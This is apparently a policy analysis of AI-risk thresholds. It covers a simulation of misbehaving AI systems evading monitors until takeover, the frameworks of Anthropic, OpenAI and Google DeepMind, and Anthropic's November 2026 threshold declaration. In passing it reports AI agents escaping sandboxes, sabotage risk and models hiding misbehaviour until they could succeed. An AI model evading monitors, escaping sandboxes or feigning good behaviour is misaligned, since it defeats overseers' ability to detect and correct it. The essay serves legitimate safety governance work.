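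In the full model, uncooperative systems also get better at evading monitors, and the share settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary. Halving the assumed leakage, tripling the monitoring effort, or increasing the rate of repair about sixfold would each keep the share below 10%. Slightly more pessimistic assumptions lead to a complete takeover.

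EleutherAI also ran the model with many combinations of plausible values, and 35% of these simulated futures ended well. It then tested a simple warning rule, which checks whether the observed rate of misbehaviour is higher than today's at the point where AI does as much of the development work as people do. Of the futures where the rate was no higher, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of those where it was higher.

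These percentages imply that the rule would catch nearly nine in ten of the bad futures but would also raise a false alarm in about two thirds of the good ones. Waiting to apply the rule until AI does five times as much work as people would raise the first figure to about 93% and lower the second to about half. But waiting leaves less time to respond. Among the futures in which the uncooperative share eventually exceeds 20%, the fastest quarter pass that level within about five months of AI matching human labour, so a 12-month response would be far too slow for them.

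The strongest objection is to the model's inputs. The model assumes that all observed misbehaviour spreads to later systems, although almost none does today. EleutherAI expects this to change, but if only a tenth of misbehaviour spreads, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5% instead of 25%. EleutherAI sets the advantage of evasion over monitoring at 2 but has no strong reason to prefer that to 10. The model also assumes that leakage stays constant and that nobody changes policy as the problem grows.

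Another objection is that the most dangerous systems might behave well until they had a good chance of success, in which case no trend in observed misbehaviour would reveal them. EleutherAI partly agrees. Every good future in its simulations has a bad counterpart with almost the same observed record, so "a clean record never certifies safety". But it replies that most bad futures do show some warning, because uncooperative systems need time to develop new ways of hiding.

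EleutherAI presents the forecasting model as a proof of concept. Its forecast is too sensitive to guesses to set a threshold, so it is more useful for deciding what to measure. EleutherAI proposes keeping old AI models, and records of the work they did, so that researchers can apply each new audit to them. When new audits stop finding more misbehaviour in an old model, researchers probably know how often it misbehaves and what share of the misbehaviour the original audit missed. Anthropic's published results already show newer audits finding more misbehaviour in the same models. A threshold therefore has to specify the version of the test, because a better audit may raise the measured rate of misbehaviour even when the models behave no worse.

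### Gaming, guesswork and the power to decide

If reaching a threshold triggers burdensome precautions, companies have a reason to avoid reaching it. They now benefit from high capability scores, which attract customers. But if a 9-hour horizon triggered a year of expensive precautions, a company might prefer a score of 8.5 hours. It could give the model poor tools during the test, delay testing or argue that a new model was only a minor update. Risk thresholds have the same weakness, because estimating risk involves so much judgement that a company can often reach the answer it wants.

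Outside evaluators can make it harder for a company to hold down its test scores by choosing the tasks, keeping some of them secret and testing at unannounced times. Koessler and colleagues also suggest splitting a risk estimate among separate assessors, each of whom judges only one step on the way to harm and so has less control over the total. Combining different kinds of evidence also helps, because a company can hold down one test score more easily than it can hide the same progress from its customers, staff and chip suppliers. These measures don't remove the incentive to hide progress, but a company would have to deceive more people to succeed.

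The danger level is a guess, but exponential growth limits the effect of a wrong one. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, setting the level twice too high delays the warning by 3.6 months, and setting it ten times too high delays it by a year. People can therefore choose a range of danger levels, use the low end to trigger responses that are easy to make, and keep drastic responses for stronger evidence. Refusing to guess doesn't avoid the problem, because a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it wrote the level down.

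A threshold should change as evidence improves, but companies have strong incentives to decide after a model crosses it that the risk was acceptable. One safeguard would be to let a company lower its threshold at any time, but raise it only at scheduled reviews, with published reasons and before a model comes close to it.

Even a well-chosen threshold has no effect unless someone is required to act when it is crossed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's framework for telling staff to measure models' accuracy on biology tests without stating what accuracy would cause concern. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels do not specify who declares a level or what that person must then do.

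Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the next step. They consider regulators the most legitimate choice because the public bears much of the risk. A company can act sooner because it sees its own data first, but it also loses the most by stopping. A workable rule would name who declares that a model has crossed the threshold, set a deadline for that decision, and start the response automatically if the deadline passes. The time allowed for the decision is part of *R*. If a committee needs two months to decide, the alarm in the example has to be set at about 6 hours instead of 9.

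## Which thresholds have been adopted, and what happened when one was reached?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written thresholds for AI-driven research into their safety policies. Anthropic declared on 10 November 2026 that it had reached its threshold. METR thinks the company may already have crossed it nearly four months earlier. The declaration made outside review harder to avoid, but it did not by itself require Anthropic to pause or slow down.

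### Three companies' thresholds

The table compares the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, so the OpenAI and Google DeepMind texts may no longer be in force.

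| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven research | AI could replace all research staff, or plausibly doubles the pace of progress | High: AI helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past, or could replace any Google team that works on improving AI |
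| Evading oversight | Sabotage by a heavily relied-on AI system is plausible | No threshold, only a commitment to study the subject | Without extra safeguards, staff cannot rule out that a model seriously undermines human control |
| Evidence | Tests, trends and staff judgement, explained in risk reports | Automated tests and deeper studies by experts | Early-warning tests, with alert levels below the threshold |
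| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| What must follow | Risk reports, sometimes with outside review; delay only in certain competitive situations | High: stronger security. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a written safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

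The thresholds for AI-driven research differ widely. Progress at three times the old pace would be well past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a fivefold speedup lasting several months. Google DeepMind gives no number, so at almost any speed its staff could disagree about whether progress was "substantially" faster.

OpenAI's Critical level triggers the firmest response, a halt to further development, but it would be reached very late. If research runs five times as fast, safeguards that take a year to design would be ready only after what used to be five years of progress. OpenAI's framework describes the fivefold speedup as a lagging indicator and the superhuman research agent as a leading one.

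Thresholds for evading oversight are vaguer. None of the three texts ties a response to a monitor evasion rate or to the share of runs in which agents leave a sandbox, although the companies and the UK AI Security Institute now measure both. Staff therefore have to decide case by case whether a rise in either number means sabotage has become plausible.

### What the law requires

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that company frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Lawmakers have mostly required companies to have thresholds and let them set the levels.

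SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and it lists a model evading its developer's control as one of the causes. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The RAISE Act will impose similar duties, and METR groups Illinois's SB 315 with these laws in its reference guide for company staff.

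The EU Code of Practice is more demanding than the American laws. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their models have not reached, and estimate when their models will reach it. The lead-time formula requires such an estimate. Companies may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable with a margin of safety. But neither the Code nor the American laws sets a numerical threshold for acceleration or for evasion of oversight.

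Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and handles legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate documents. A promise made only in the voluntary policy may therefore be harder to enforce than one in the legally required framework. Lorica thinks METR's findings at Anthropic also raise the basic question for regulators of what counts as AI-driven self-improvement.

### How Anthropic defines a doubling

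Anthropic's policy sets out two ways to reach the threshold for automated research, one of which is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In September, METR thought that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate this work. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that near-full automation is plausible by the end of 2027.

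The November declaration concerned the other way, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration". It has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- That progress is also twice as fast as the fastest extended period before AI contributed much, measured over at least three generations of models.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

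Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of normal progress into one. In Anthropic's example, compute and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold a year, so models' capability, measured in effective compute, grows ninefold. Doubled progress would multiply effective compute by 81 in a year. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years. In the policy, Anthropic warns against confusing doubled progress with doubled productivity among researchers.

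Anthropic revised the definition in July to clarify how it applies when AI speeds up research while other factors slow it down. Suppose the company's fastest earlier pace was 15 index points a year, but ideas have become so hard to find that it would now gain only 8 without AI. If it gains 16 with AI, AI has doubled the pace, but the threshold is 30, twice the fastest earlier pace. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and considers a steady overall pace weak evidence of that. But the revised threshold would miss a different danger. AI systems that contribute half of a company's progress are doing a lot of research that people may not fully understand, even if the overall pace has barely changed.

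In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels, the lower of which was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. The July 2026 policy has only one level, but says it "may be sensible" to introduce earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder responses. Without such thresholds, a company can go directly from no formal warning to the most serious one.

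### From "not yet" to "met"

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Anthropic's revised threshold takes effect |
| 15 July | Date of the models that METR later reviews |
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report puts the speedup from AI below two |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 and rates the risk from automated research as low |
| By 3 November | An amended securities filing says Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
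| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the August report |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2 without treating the threshold as reached |
| 10 November | A further amended filing says Anthropic has met the threshold |

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's reading of the report, says that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but sounded less convinced of it, because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models. The company therefore had to rely more on estimates of its own speed.

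The public version put the speedup below two, but the private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 for one leading indicator from figures in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

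"Less than two" and "roughly two" are both accurate descriptions of 1.97, but the first leads readers to think the company is on the safe side of its threshold, while the second leads them to ask what happens next. When an estimate is this close to a threshold, a company should publish the number and its uncertainty.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, so low risk is not evidence that a company hasn't crossed its threshold.

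Anthropic's later statements, in autumn, were mixed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the model well below the company's human researchers and described its effect on the pace of research as "in line with current trends". That is not reassuring, because progress that follows the trend could still reach the threshold. Mowshowitz notes that later that month the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5.

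*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Anthropic's amended IPO filing included new text on AI safety. Cotra quotes the filing's statement that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

Anthropic then released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected strongly that Anthropic had not counted the threshold for automated research as triggered, days after METR had estimated a speedup of about 1.9. He thinks such decisions come down to "vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data, the numbers rise with each model, and somebody then decides whether they have risen enough.

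A day after the release, Anthropic's next amended filing said the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The two statements may be consistent, since the system card assessed one model and the filing assessed the company's direction. Even so, someone who read only the system card would have reached the opposite conclusion from someone who read the investor filing.

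METR says the July models may have crossed the threshold. If they did, up to 118 days passed before the declaration. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the task horizon would have slightly more than doubled in 118 days.

### What the policy then required

Anthropic's early policies committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

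The present policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, its own plans are to:

- run ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems
- test its models' alignment systematically, and test the methods used to do so
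- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish risk reports on all of this, with review by at least one outside party

Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets and "not hard commitments". Some of the work toward these goals began long before November. Anthropic reported in April that it had launched the planned security projects.

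Anthropic recommends much more for the industry. A developer at this level should make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers and its own staff, including the chief executive, could not misuse or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models have no dangerous goals, and treat the evidence with suspicion because AI systems may have produced much of it. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet this standard alone.

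A model that reaches the threshold is also labeled "highly capable", which triggers two kinds of firm obligation. If a risk report covers such a model and omits information that an outside safety researcher would consider important, Anthropic must have the report reviewed externally. The reviewers see a nearly complete version and publish their comments, including on whether the redactions were justified.

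The deadlines for this are long. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so the next one could come as late as 14 February 2027. It then has a week to give reviewers the material it gives its board, and asks them to comment within 30 days. If Anthropic used all of that time, outside comments would arrive around 23 March, 133 days after the declaration. A faster rule requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed, but a declaration based on future models need not trigger that rule.

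The label also fits the declaration badly because it applies to a model, while dramatic acceleration describes a company's rate of progress. If Anthropic expects to cross the threshold because of models that don't exist yet, it is unclear whether any current model is "highly capable". Anthropic could resolve this by applying the label to every model it uses for research from the date of the declaration.

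The other obligation is to delay development or release, but it depends on competitors:

| Situation when Anthropic has a highly capable model | Must it delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Yes, until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained or it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Yes, until its own safety matches theirs |
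| Several close competitors, at least one with weak safeguards | No |

The last row describes the situation in which a race is most dangerous. Anthropic argues that if it stopped there, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it could no longer do safety research on the best models. The argument has some force, but every competitor can make it too, and if they all act on it, nobody stops. The rule also requires "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies' secret models and safeguards, which Anthropic will rarely have. The policy says Anthropic would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but it gives no criteria.

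### Observed or expected

The word "expect" in Anthropic's definition allowed the company to warn before its models had demonstrably doubled the pace. This is the definition's main strength, because an observed doubling takes months to confirm. Several new models have to appear before anyone can draw a reliable trend, and by then the company has been working at the new speed for some time.

The threshold is unclear because the policy doesn't say how soon the doubling must come or how confident the company must be. In August Anthropic privately thought it plausible that the speedup already exceeded a factor of two. Whether it also expected a doubling within six months depends on what "expected" means. A clearer rule would trigger the response when the company or an outside forecaster estimates at least a 30% chance of doubled progress within the next six months.

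A rule that triggers at a set probability of danger would also handle measurement error better. METR's interval for the acceleration in index scores ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so no one could tell from those scores alone whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold of 2. A company that considers a missed danger ten times as bad as a false alarm should act once the probability of danger passes about 9%.

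The policy is more cautious about causes, requiring only that AI plausibly played a role. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, according to Brinsa. The plausibility standard suits an early warning because such disagreements could have postponed the declaration indefinitely if the policy had required proof that AI was responsible.

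### Faster than when?

A threshold defined as a ratio also depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 index points a year is 2.1 times an earlier pace of 14 points, but only 1.9 times an earlier pace of 15, so a one-point difference in the earlier pace determines whether the company has crossed a twofold threshold.

Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, during METR's reference period, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. To guard against this, Anthropic's policy uses the fastest extended period instead of an average one. But if AI already helped researchers noticeably in 2025, that year is too fast to serve as a no-AI baseline, and the true ratio is higher than 1.9.

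OpenAI's fixed comparison with 2024 is simpler and harder to adjust after the fact, although it doesn't separate AI's contribution from that of more compute or staff. Anthropic could combine the advantages of both approaches by publishing its baseline as a number now, for example "the threshold is 30 points a year on this version of the index." Outsiders could then see how close each new model brings the company to the threshold, and no one could choose the reference period after the result is known.

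### A company judging its own threshold

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on a risk report. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, only if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors pose anyway.

The decision came when a lot of money was at stake. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week after the declaration, set out a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, raising $56 billion to $63 billion before costs. The trust can generally choose a majority of the board, but a company that the founders control will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that faster self-improvement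 is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic tells investors the company will lose to its rivals without it. Reaching the threshold is therefore a sign of business success as well as a warning under the safety policy.

The share sale may also have encouraged disclosure. US investors can sue a company that leaves important facts out of a securities filing, whereas a voluntary policy carries no comparable penalty. This could explain why the threshold appeared in the filing before a safety document, though Anthropic has not said so.

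After METR's assessment, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, Brinsa reports. That is a fair defence of the August wording. Anthropic also gave METR the private report which showed that its public and private accounts differed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, otherwise a frequent critic, was grateful that the company had disclosed alarming information it could have withheld.

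The timing of revisions is a more persistent problem. The July definition took effect one week before the date of the models that METR judged might have crossed it. In May 2025, Anthropic had dropped the requirement that its next security standard withstand sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first applied that standard. Anthropic published reasons for both changes. It defended the May change by arguing that the main threat was large numbers of users misusing an unguarded model, and that theft by a few staff would hardly change that threat. The reasons may be good, but when a company changes a requirement days before having to meet it, outsiders can't tell whether the change is a correction or an excuse. Three months' notice of any change that makes a threshold harder to reach would remove most of the suspicion.

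### Incidents prompted more action than the threshold

Cotra reports that by late September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had said they had slowed some reinforcement learning to improve safety. They did so after the summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, and more than six weeks before Anthropic declared that it had reached any threshold for automated research. Anthropic also raised its risk rating for catastrophic misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its September system card attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents were disclosed.

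| Trigger | What the companies did |
|---|---|
| Incidents in summer 2026 | Slowed some training; Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk |
| Anthropic's threshold, 10 November | Disclosed it to investors; outside review becomes compulsory if the next risk report is heavily redacted |

Incidents are useful triggers because they have victims outside the company, require no baseline estimate, and show engineers what to fix. But they come after the harm. The rising rate of rule-breaking in OpenAI's training runs could have prompted the same slowdown before the attack if the company had been measuring it and had agreed on a level at which to act.

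The indicators played some part in calls for a slowdown. Cotra says that the incidents, together with signs of faster AI progress, convinced a number of researchers and industry leaders that companies should slow down soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of them. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will let in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only alongside the rest of the industry. Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

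Cotra accepts that lasting safety will need common technical standards, enforced across the industry and between countries. She still wants companies to slow down voluntarily where necessary, and thinks they could do more of it. The September slowdowns support her view, since two competitors each reported slowing part of their training without a law or a treaty. They don't show that either could sustain a full pause, which would be a much greater sacrifice.

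Thresholds can prompt action when the response is ready. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. The company had not established that the model had reached the threshold, but it had prepared the safeguards and could still release the model. The threshold for automated research is harder to act on, because much of the security it requires doesn't exist yet and the obvious immediate response is to slow research, which is what a company in a race least wants to do.

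Acceleration also differs from sandbox escapes because no single event will reveal it. Outsiders can find an agent's posts on a wiki, but they won't happen to discover that a company's research has doubled in speed. If companies respond only to incidents, they may never respond to acceleration. Anthropic has already tried slowing reinforcement learning, and it could make that the response to its threshold, slowing whenever progress doubles until outside reviewers confirm that specified safety work is finished.
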